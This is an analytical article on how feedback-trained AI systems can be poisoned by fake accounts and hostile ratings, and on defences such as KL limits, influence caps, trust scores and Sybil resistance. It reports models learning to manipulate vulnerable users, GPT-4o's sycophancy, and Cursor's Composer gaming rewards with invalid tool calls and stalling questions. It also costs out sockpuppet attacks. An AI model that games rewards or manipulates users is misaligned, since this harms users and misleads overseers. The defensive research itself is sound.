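- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skip essential medication, and were pleased afterwards if they did it.
- In political conversations, users wanted agreement with their views, however extreme.

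Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The model encouraged a recovering addict to take heroin before a stressful evening, claimed to have made bookings that had failed, and played down the risks of skipping medication. Before training, it had behaved well apart from some lapses in the advice conversations. The harmful responses arose from random variation in the model's own output, and training on the ratings reinforced them.

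Not every therapy user would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to as little as 2%. The model's prompt included notes on each user, which described the users who rewarded these answers as gullible, for example, and the others as independent. The model learned to behave harmfully towards the 2% and normally towards everyone else. In one example, two versions of a man named "Mateo" described losing his temper at work and at home. The model helped the independent Mateo look for the causes of his anger and told the gullible one to assert his dominance.

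The small number of susceptible users offers little protection. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation raises their ratings by one point but lowers everyone else's by one point. Manipulating everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it, but manipulating only the susceptible users changes the average by +0.02, so training encourages it. To do this, the model must tell the two groups apart. If it recognises 90% of susceptible users, manipulation raises the average rating only while the model misidentifies fewer than about 1.8% of the others. Storing personal notes about users in memory makes this accuracy much easier to reach.

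In follow-up experiments where half of the users were susceptible, the model could learn which users to target from arbitrary traits, subtle differences in their first messages, or how they replied to it, even if the notes did not mention gullibility. This suggests that an attacker could create sockpuppets that share a trait, such as an occupation, and have them all reward a harmful kind of answer. Real users with that occupation might then receive such answers, while tests on other users would not reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues list malicious steering among the possible sources of bad feedback.

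### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

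The tests were also of little use on models trained without the remedy. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and the model that targeted 2% of therapy users scored about the same as the original. General tests miss such targeted behaviour for the same reason they miss hidden triggers in poisoned models.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each conversation and filter out harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions: a plain instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and harmful behaviour remained.

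In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the overt harm, but training on the borderline cases it let through still produced a model that behaved harmfully. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking at all. For example, it suggested to one user that a weekend of subtitled films might be tiring. A user would eventually discover a false booking, but might never suspect this kind of advice.

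The users in this study were language models, and their ratings were deliberately easy to exploit, so the results can't show how often real ratings would teach a model to manipulate people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a less extreme audience. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different backgrounds chose between them in pairs. The researchers then trained each model on the messages the majority preferred.

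Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons between trained and original models. On social media, one version of Qwen3-8B won 57.5% of contests against the original, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Greater popularity doesn't always come with more disinformation, however. With the same method, Llama-3.1-8B also became more popular, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In sales pitches, one version of Qwen misrepresented products 1.4% of the time, up from 0.9%, yet gained almost nothing in sales.

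El and Zou also checked one result with people, who preferred a trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So at least some of what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT provides a case with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

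OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

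An invented example illustrates how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 0.6 points lower on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's lead is

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w.

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one only when w is below 0.4; above that, the flattering answer scores higher. The operator can reverse the ranking by moving w past 0.4, even if no user changes how they rate. When w is close to 0.4, a small campaign of hostile ratings could also reverse it.

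According to OpenAI, nobody attacked ChatGPT in this case. The ratings came from ordinary users, and OpenAI's mistake was in how it used them. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that added or removed only the ratings, so it isn't known how much of the sycophancy they caused.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on automatic tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the model had just learned to do well on. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

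### Cursor's live retraining

OpenAI described five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Cursor retrains its models on user behaviour many times faster. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company turns acceptances and rejections into rewards. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

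0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result before releasing it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In trials that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the company measured these changes:

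| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Composer also learned two ways to game the rewards. One was to issue invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Tool commands perform actions such as reading files, and Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid one, so the model was never penalized for them. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

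The other was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The Tab formula shows how such an incentive can arise, since doing nothing gets a reward of 0, which is better than any action with a negative expected reward. Making no suggestion was often the right choice for Tab, but a programming agent that only asks questions is useless. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

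Both problems came from gaps in Cursor's own reward rules, not from attacks. Cursor closed those two gaps, but it reports that a later model, Composer 2.5, also gamed its rewards in unexpected ways, this time in artificial training tasks.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will object if the model cheats, which turns each attempt into a bug report. This is plausible for a broken command or an endless series of questions, but much less plausible for flaws that users cannot see, such as insecure code that runs normally, or flaws that they enjoy, such as the flattery in GPT-4o.

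The five-hour cycle would also give an attacker several chances a day to manipulate the feedback and see whether the model had changed. One account would probably achieve little, since Cursor needs large batches of data to learn from users' noisy responses. A coordinated group might do better if it concentrated on a rare kind of task. Its members would only have to keep flawed edits in their code, without rating anything.

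## Limiting how far feedback can move a system

OpenAI and Cursor corrected their rewards only after their models had learned to exploit them. *Bounded adaptation* is any rule that limits how far or how fast feedback can move a system. The operator might limit the model's drift from an earlier version, the weight of each account's ratings, or the subjects on which ratings count. These rules apply regardless of a user's motive, so they restrict honest users too.

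### Staying close to a reference model

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, turns the KL divergence, the usual measure of drift from a reference model, into a statement about behaviour. If the divergence between two models is D, the probability of any event differs between them by at most

√(D/2).

With D = 0.02, the bound is √0.01, or 0.1. If the reference model recommends a certain brand in 30% of its answers, the new model can do so in at most 40%. The inequality holds for every event, including those the operator never thought to test.

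A limit on divergence from the reference model restricts honest feedback as tightly as malicious feedback. If the reference model gives short answers half the time and every user prefers them, a limit of 0.02 lets the share of short answers rise only to 60%.

The KL penalty used in training protects much less than this calculation suggests, partly because a penalty is not a hard limit. Training maximises the reward minus β × D, where β sets the strength of the penalty. As *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the best solution to this kind of problem is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted:

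π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose the reference model gives a false answer 1% of the time and the true answer otherwise, and β is 0.1. If poisoned feedback makes the reward for the false answer 0.1 points higher than the reward for the true one, the false answer's probability rises to 2.7%. A lead of 0.5 points raises it to 60%, and a lead of one point to 99.6%. A large enough reward can therefore overcome the penalty for any answer that has a nonzero probability under the reference model. An operator could impose a firm limit by stopping training once D reaches a set value.

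Even a hard limit does little to protect a narrow subject if D is an average over prompts. Suppose the average must stay below 0.02, and one prompt makes up 0.001 of all traffic. If nothing else changes, the divergence on that prompt can reach 20, because 0.001 × 20 = 0.02. The model could then always give an answer that the reference model would give once in 485 million attempts. Pinsker's inequality would still hold, because it only limits how much more common an event can become across all traffic, here to ten percentage points. These two gaps help explain how the coin-toss attack could plant its false claim despite KTO's penalty.

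Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting to preference data. Their remedy changes one line of DPO so that it relies on a different measure, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a rare answer becomes common. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 100% produces a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. For the answer that starts with odds of one in 485 million, the figures are 20 and about 485 million. If the operator held the average chi-squared divergence to 0.02, the probability of that answer on the rare prompt could rise only to about 0.02%.

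The protection is much weaker for answers that the reference model already gives occasionally. Raising an answer's probability from 5% to 100% produces a chi-squared divergence of 19, which would fit within the rare prompt's allowance of 20. In the wag experiment, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training. Huang and colleagues also designed their method for data that is limited rather than hostile. It is pessimistic about responses the data barely covers, but an attacker's ratings would supply the missing coverage.

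The choice of reference model also matters. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit cannot reliably control an advanced agent when the reference model only predicts what a trusted person would do. This is partly because a good predictor assigns some probability to anything it can't rule out. If it gives a harmful action a probability of one in 1,000, an agent can take that action with certainty at a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats. The researchers considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show exactly this failure, but they found signs of it when they trained a language model. Their proposed alternative, the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do", is only theoretical.

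Changes that stay within the limit can also add up over several rounds of training. Many operators retrain repeatedly, and some may use the latest version as the new reference. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when training also updates the reference, the change in each round is limited but the final result is not necessarily constrained. The table shows how common an answer that starts at 1% could become if every round allowed a divergence of 0.02 on that prompt.

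| Rounds of training | Reference reset each round | Original reference kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 14% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 30% | 3.6% |
| 7 | 49% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 3.6% |

The limits for the ten rounds add up to 0.2, but the final model's divergence from the original is about 3.0, because KL divergences do not add up like distances. With a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, ten rounds would take about two days. Permanently keeping the original model as the reference would prevent this, but it would also stop the model from gradually learning something useful from many honest users. A compromise would be to set a tight limit for each round and a looser one relative to the original model.

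### Capping each account's influence

A KL limit takes no account of how many people supplied the feedback. Averaging gives each rater a limited say, but how limited depends on how many others there are. Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1 and that F sockpuppets join H honest raters. The average can move by at most

F/(F + H).

On a scale from 0 to 1, 200 sockpuppets can move an item's average rating by at most about 0.02 if 10,000 honest people have rated it, and by at most 0.8 if only 50 have. The shift reaches 0.8 only if every honest rating is at the opposite end of the scale, but if the honest ratings average 0.5, the sockpuppets can still move the result by 0.4.

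A median does better in the first case. The 200 sockpuppets can move it only from the 50th to the 51st percentile of the honest ratings, and those two values may be almost the same. In the second case it fails, because the sockpuppets are a majority and can choose the result. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) points out that large platforms always have items that no honest person has rated, and that a single malicious rater can set the median of those at will.

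They therefore look for a rule under which removing any one rater changes an item's score by no more than a chosen amount, L. F malicious raters can then move a score by at most F × L. They prove that neither the average nor the median has this property, and propose a *regularised median*, the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − rating|.

The first term pulls the score towards zero, more strongly the further the score is from zero. Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same force, however extreme the rating is. If k people all give an item the same positive rating, its score is k × L or their rating, whichever is smaller. With L = 0.1, a lone rater who gives an item a rating of a million moves its score to 0.1.

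Honest raters face the same cap. The table assumes that everyone who rates an item gives it a 1.

| L | Honest raters needed for a score of 1 | Score that 200 sockpuppets can give an unrated item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

If 200 sockpuppets together could move any item's score by at most 0.02, a good video would need 10,000 fans before its score reflected their opinion. Setting the prior strength of a steerable reward model involves the same tradeoff, because a stronger prior reduces the effect of honest examples as well as hostile ones.

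A variant of the rule limits this drawback to items with few ratings. It clips each rating to a window around the regularised median, then averages the clipped ratings. The window widens as more people rate the item. For ratings between −1 and 1 and L = 0.1, the result equals the plain average once 80 people have rated the item.

Allouah and colleagues combine both rules in a voting system called Mehestan, which also corrects for the fact that some people rate more harshly than others. If all raters share the same underlying opinion, Mehestan is guaranteed to recover it once the number of raters per item exceeds

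(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)².

For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and with L = 0.1, this comes to 1,280 raters per item. Fewer may be enough in practice. In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody attacked, and made Mehestan much more resilient to malicious voters than it was without a limit. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the trade-off.

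A cap on each account is of little use against someone with unlimited accounts. Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which ones to recommend, therefore also limits the combined weight of accounts it does not trust. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022), in *Solidago*, describe how this works. Users start with full trust, a score of 1, if their email address comes from a domain where it is hard to create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization's. Others can gain trust when existing users vouch for them. A vouch from a fully trusted user is worth

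0.8/(5 + number of people that user vouches for).

A user who vouches for one person gives that person 0.13 trust, while a user who vouches for 1,000 people gives each of them less than 0.001, for a total of 0.8. Hoang and colleagues prove that all of a user's vouches, including any further vouches by the people they introduced, can add at most four times that user's trust to the system. Since no account's trust can exceed 1, a corrupt but fully trusted user could add no more trust than four fully trusted accounts hold, however many fake accounts they created.

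Tournesol gives untrusted accounts some weight on each video so that newcomers' ratings also count. Their combined extra weight cannot exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If 20 fully trusted people have rated a video publicly, the limit is 4, and 200 sockpuppets would get a weight of 0.02 each. Tournesol then combines the ratings with a variant of the regularised median. With L = 0.1, a total weight of 4 can move the resulting score by at most 0.4, which could take the displayed score from 0 to about 37 on a scale from −100 to 100. If no trusted user had rated the video, the weight limit would be 2, which could take the displayed score from 0 to about 20.

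This protection reduces the influence of honest newcomers. If 50 of them had rated the same video, each would have a weight of 0.08. Once the 200 sockpuppets arrived, each newcomer's weight would fall to 0.016, and the group's combined weight from 4 to 0.8. The attacker would have removed most of the newcomers' influence even if the attack achieved nothing else. Users who keep their ratings private also lose half their weight, because outsiders can't check private ratings for manipulation.

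Another of Tournesol's choices makes some attacks easier. It targets roughly the 20th percentile of users' scores, rather than the median, to favour videos that nearly everyone likes over videos that divide people. Pulling down a popular video's score then takes about a fifth of the total weight, while pushing up an unpopular one's takes about four-fifths. With 20 trusted raters, untrusted accounts can hold at most 4 of 24 units of weight, or 17%. With 10 trusted raters, they can hold 3 of 13, or 23%, which could be enough to pull down a well-liked video's score.

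Tournesol has used this system since September 2023. When Hoang and colleagues described it, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos. The average video had therefore appeared in about 11 comparisons, often several by the same person, so the cap probably keeps many scores well below what their raters would give. Hoang and colleagues tested resistance to attack only on simulated users. A lower L resisted attack better when many users were hostile but was less accurate when most were honest.

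### Influence that users earn

Tournesol's trust scores depend on who vouches for a user, not on whether the user's ratings turn out to be useful. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises an alternative they introduced in 2007, the *influence limiter*. It lets raters earn influence by improving other people's recommendations.

The system keeps a separate record for each person who receives recommendations, such as Anna. When someone else rates an item, the system records how the rating changed its prediction for Anna. If Anna later rates the item herself, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse, and raises or lowers the rater's credit accordingly. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the rater can do no more harm than the good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance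 of c/n. Here n is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept.

Each account can then do at most c/n net damage, so n accounts together can do at most c. This limit holds even if there are no honest raters, whereas an average protects an item only when enough honest people have rated it. A rater who wants as much influence as possible also does best by rating honestly.

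The drawback is that the system largely ignores honest newcomers at first. To see how long that lasts, suppose the system applies a share of each suggested change equal to the rater's credit, up to a maximum of 1. If each of a good rater's suggestions would reduce the error by 0.1 when applied in full, every rating multiplies the rater's credit by about 1.1. The table assumes c is 1.

| Fake accounts to withstand | Starting credit | Good ratings before full influence |
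|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 97 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 145 |

The waiting time grows only with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts. Resnick and Sami proved a similar limit for the algorithm itself: the information it discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c). But few people rate 145 items that one particular stranger will also rate, so the wait can still be long.

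In 2008, they proved that no algorithm could do fundamentally better. Any recommender that limits the total damage from n fake accounts to c must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater proportional to log(n/c). The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 10,000 accounts guess whether Anna will like each film, about ten of them will get the first ten films right by luck. The expected number of perfect records among the guessers falls below one only after about 14 films, or about 20 with a million accounts. Until then, an honest rater with a perfect record looks like a lucky guesser, and the system has to restrict both. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, the system can never trust anyone, so a useful recommender needs some other way to keep the number down, such as the cost of creating accounts, which the next section covers.

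The bound on damage counts only the immediate change to a prediction, but a fake rating can also distort later predictions, for example by making the attacker's account look similar to Anna's. Resnick and Sami consider this threat especially serious because an attacker can easily work out how a well-known algorithm will respond. The bound also limits only net damage, so an attacker could rate hundreds of uncontroversial films accurately and use all the credit to promote one fraudulent product. The total error would stay within the limit, but Anna might not think the good film recommendations make up for the bad one.

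The method also relies on Anna to notice when a recommendation was bad, which is reasonable for films. But in a programming assistant, someone who promoted insecure code that runs normally would earn credit from every satisfied user.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) applies a similar idea to users who must decide whether to interact with one another. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. The worst-case loss per user does not depend on the size of the community and grows more slowly than the average number of interactions.

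### Proving a limit for a system that keeps learning

A model that retrains on feedback is harder to analyse than the rules above, which combine ratings into scores, because an attacker can watch how the model responds and adjust. Most proofs that bound the effect of poisoned data assume that the attacker corrupts a dataset once, before training begins. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for bounding the effect of an attacker who sees the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned item accordingly.

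In their simplest example, the system estimates an average from ratings that arrive one at a time:

new estimate = (1 − η − ησ) × old estimate + η × rating.

The learning rate, η, determines how much each rating counts, and σ is the strength of a pull towards zero. Suppose honest ratings average 0, while a share ε of all ratings comes from an attacker who always submits a 1. In the long run, the estimate settles around

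ε/(1 + σ).

If 5% of ratings are hostile, the estimate is about 0.05 with no pull and 0.025 with σ = 1. But σ = 1 also halves the estimate when nobody attacks, so honest ratings that averaged 0.6 would produce an estimate of 0.3.

The learning rate does not appear in the result, so a slower system ends up just as far off but takes longer to get there. Without the pull, half of the shift happens within 69 ratings if η is 0.01, and within 693 if η is 0.001. Limiting the speed gives the operator time to notice an attack, but only limiting the distance reduces its final effect.

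For more complicated systems, Bose and colleagues calculate a *certificate*, a number that the attacker's average success can't exceed whatever strategy the attacker uses. The calculation uses a function λ(θ), where θ stands for the current state of the model. It works like a record of how much damage the attacker has prepared for later. For every possible state and every poisoned item the attacker might submit, the researchers add the current damage to the expected change in λ:

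damage(θ) + expected λ(new θ) − λ(θ).

The largest value of this sum is the certificate. An attacker may do little damage now to do more later, but this raises λ, so the sum already includes it. Over a long period, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, leaving only the average damage. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit, and the researchers search among quadratic functions for the one that gives the lowest limit.

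They then use the certificate to choose the learning rate and pull. On datasets similar to the one they want to protect, they look for the values that minimise the ordinary error plus κ times the certificate. A larger κ gives more weight to security and less to accuracy.

One test used a reward model trained on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored responses for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. BERT, an existing language model, converted each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and the reward model multiplied these by learned weights and added up the results. Both the certificates and actual attacks showed that this reward model was vulnerable under poor settings. Settings chosen with the method had lower certificates. In separate tests on images, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, no attack did more damage than the certificate allowed.

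The attacker in these experiments was stronger than a feedback attacker because it knew the model's weights and could submit any list of numbers within a fixed size. The certificates should therefore also hold for a feedback attacker, but may be much higher than necessary.

The defended models are far simpler than the ones companies deploy. The method covers estimates of an average and models that add up weighted inputs. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning for future work. A certificate for the small reward model in the HelpSteer test would not apply to a language model later trained on its scores.

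Like the average KL divergence, the certificate limits an average. In the image experiments, the attacker's goal was to raise the error across all ordinary data, so the certificate could be low even if the system failed seriously on a rare subject. An operator can instead calculate a certificate for a narrow subject, but has to think of the subject first. The method also assumes a fixed share of poisoned data, and on an obscure subject nearly all the feedback could come from the attacker.

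### Behaviour that feedback cannot change

Resnick and Sami point out that a recommender could be perfectly secure if it discarded all ratings and made arbitrary recommendations. An operator can apply the same idea to selected behaviours. For example, if ratings have no effect on whether a model explains how to make a weapon, attackers cannot change that behaviour however many ratings they submit.

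One way to do this is to split the reward into a fixed part and a part that learns from users:

total score = f(response) + p(response), with p always between −b and b.

Feedback can move one response's learned score up to b and another's down to −b, a difference of 2b. If the safe response leads by more than 2b on the fixed part of the score, feedback cannot reverse the order. With b = 1 and a lead of three points, the safe response still leads by at least one point, which gives it a Bradley-Terry probability of at least 73%. Where the fixed scores are equal, such as on whether to use bullet points, users can decide freely. The system from Cai and colleagues is close to this design, but a user's examples can change the weight on every shared scoring function, including any that measures safety.

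This guarantee depends entirely on the fixed part. If f has a flaw, a model that searches for high scores may find it. And if f wrongly prefers one response by more than 2b, honest users cannot correct the mistake, however many object.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for leaving as much as possible adjustable. Training on everyone's combined ratings favours the majority, and the paper adds that the problem is worse for people who are in the minority on several things at once. It also cites Arrow's theorem, which says that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, but concludes from it that no way of combining different preferences is neutral.

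It proposes "bounded personalization", with three categories of behaviour:

| Category | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users may change it | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | It mainly affects the user |
| Users may change it, with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotional situations | It could reinforce harmful patterns |
| It must stay the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms third parties | It affects other people |

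The safeguards in the middle category include telling users how the system has adapted to them and letting them correct or reset what it has learned. These measures help users whose profile someone else has corrupted, but they don't stop a hostile user who is happy with how the system has adapted. The paper also recommends that companies employ testers who try to manipulate the system into harmful adaptations.

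The categories are harder to separate than they appear in the table. The first category includes tone, but much of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025 was a matter of tone. A model that learns to sound warm and encouraging may encourage someone to stop taking their medication. To distinguish a warm tone from harmful encouragement, the system must classify each response correctly. If the classifier also learns from users' feedback, an attacker can try to change how it classifies responses instead of directly changing the behaviour it protects.

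Even the paper is inconsistent about which content should be off limits to adaptation. Its table reserves the last category for content that harms third parties, but the accompanying text also includes content that could harm the users themselves. If an adult wants blunt advice on a long fast or on climbing alone, the model could adapt to that person's wishes under the table's definition but not under the text's.

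Critics of personalisation object that shared standards make AI systems accountable, since a regulator can't easily audit a billion different versions of a model. The paper replies that personalisation and shared standards are compatible as long as the core rules stay the same for everyone. This seems right, but someone still has to choose the core rules. If no way of combining preferences is neutral, neither is any way of deciding which preferences count. A company that chooses the rules alone imposes its values on every user. If it holds a popular vote instead, attackers can rig that vote as well as the feedback.

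According to the paper, the rules can gain legitimacy through open deliberation and a right to contest them, much as laws do in societies whose members disagree. The paper does not specify who would deliberate or who would decide a complaint. Some such process is necessary because rules that ignore feedback can't improve through it, so users need another way to tell the operator when a medical guideline changes or a safety rule blocks legitimate research. Attackers can file complaints too, but unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint includes reasons that staff can check.

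## Fake accounts, hostile ratings and checks before release

Caps on each account's influence fail against an attacker with unlimited accounts, so operators also try to make accounts hard to obtain and hostile ratings easy to spot. They test each new version before release in case an attack has still got through.

### Why fake accounts are hard to rule out

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which introduced the term, deals with networks of computers that have no central authority. A computer in such a network can check whether two others are distinct by asking a trusted agency, testing them itself, or relying on reports from computers it has already accepted. Douceur proves that without a trusted agency, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

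A useful test for fake accounts must set a task that one computer could not do twice in the time allowed, such as solving a hard puzzle. But a machine with 1,000 times the power of the weakest honest participant's can pass as 1,000 participants, and a harder puzzle would shut out the weakest honest machines. Everyone must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass it repeatedly under different names.

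Vouching has a similar flaw. If a newcomer needs q vouches, any q attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of fake accounts. Tournesol addresses this by limiting the total trust that a user's vouches can create, however many accounts share it.

A company that runs a chatbot could act as the trusted authority, but it would have to make sure that nobody holds two accounts, and Douceur offers no way to do that. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, preventing duplicate accounts requires a manual or in-person check, which may be too slow or costly for a large system, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. Many companies instead rely on another organisation's records, such as a phone company's. Douceur warned that these checks can fail when that organisation changes its system for unrelated reasons.

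### What an account costs

Many platforms text new users a code to confirm that they have a phone number. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive the code for a fee. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that the average fee in the year to July 2025 was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buying one requires photo ID.

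The table applies these prices to three attacks from earlier sections, as if each service checked phone numbers.

| Attack | Accounts | UK price | US price | Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile ratings, 10 from each account | 10 | $1 | $2.60 | $49 |
| Rigging first place on Chatbot Arena, with 100 prompts per account | 450 | $45 | $117 | $2,219 |
| 1% of 100 million ratings, 20 from each account | 50,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 | $246,500 |

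A high price for verification in one country protects a service only if the service requires local phone numbers. Some of the cheapest verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The difference was largely due to virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise and block. If an attacker paid $0.26 for every attempt and 21% succeeded, each verified account would still cost only about $1.24.

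Requiring payment raises the price of an attack much more. If only accounts that paid $20 a month could influence training, the ten accounts in the first row would cost $200 and the 50,000 in the last would cost $1 million. But the model would then learn only from people who can afford the fee.

A minimum account age mostly adds delay, because an attacker can open accounts now and use them in six months. An attacker who doesn't want to wait can buy accounts that already have a good record. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* lists a shop that charged between £5 and €300 for Google Ads accounts with "high trust", and another that sold TikTok accounts which had apparently passed China's real-name check. These prices reflect more than age, so they are only a rough guide to what an account's standing is worth.

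*Proof of personhood* aims to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account. The best-known version comes from World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. World's device, the Orb, scans a person's irises. Nusca (2026) explains in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that World encrypts the result so that the company can't read it, and keeps no central database of individuals. Users later confirm who they are with an app and their phone's camera. In October 2026, World announced that Zoom and several financial firms were adopting the system.

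Encryption has not satisfied every regulator. Smalley (2025) reports in *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* that Thailand ordered World to delete 1.2 million iris scans because collecting them in return for cryptocurrency broke Thai data protection law. Brazil, the Philippines, Indonesia and Kenya had already banned the project.

*World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* (Biometric Update, 2026) also reports that only 18 million people have been scanned, so a large chatbot provider that counted only their ratings would ignore most of its users. Official ID has gaps too, as the World Bank estimates that 2.8 billion people lack digital ID (Liang, 2026, *2.8B still excluded from digital ID as new gender gaps emerge*). Checking official ID would also let a provider link private conversations to legal names.

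Even a perfect scan can't stop people from selling their accounts. CoinGape describes a screenshot, posted by the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT, of verified World accounts on sale from $0.50. One screenshot is weak evidence of the usual price, but $0.50 is only about twice the average cost of a US phone check. According to The Block, buying an account is risky because the original owner can reclaim it by visiting an Orb again, though the project concedes that its precautions are not a complete safeguard. The risk of losing the account later may not deter someone who needs it for only one afternoon of ratings.

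### Recognising a campaign

Accounts controlled by the same group often behave alike. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies used to copy the abilities of its model, Claude. In one of the three operations, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also looks for near-duplicate prompts, because a request for careful data analysis is unremarkable on its own but stands out when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. A campaign to poison ratings could leave similar traces, though that was not the aim here.

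Hostile ratings would be harder to spot than the fraudulent accounts' traffic because an attacker needs so few. Those accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 each. In the fake-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 100 hostile items were enough to change which story a small model treated as true. Ten accounts could submit 100 ratings by giving ten each over a month, which would barely register in traffic statistics.

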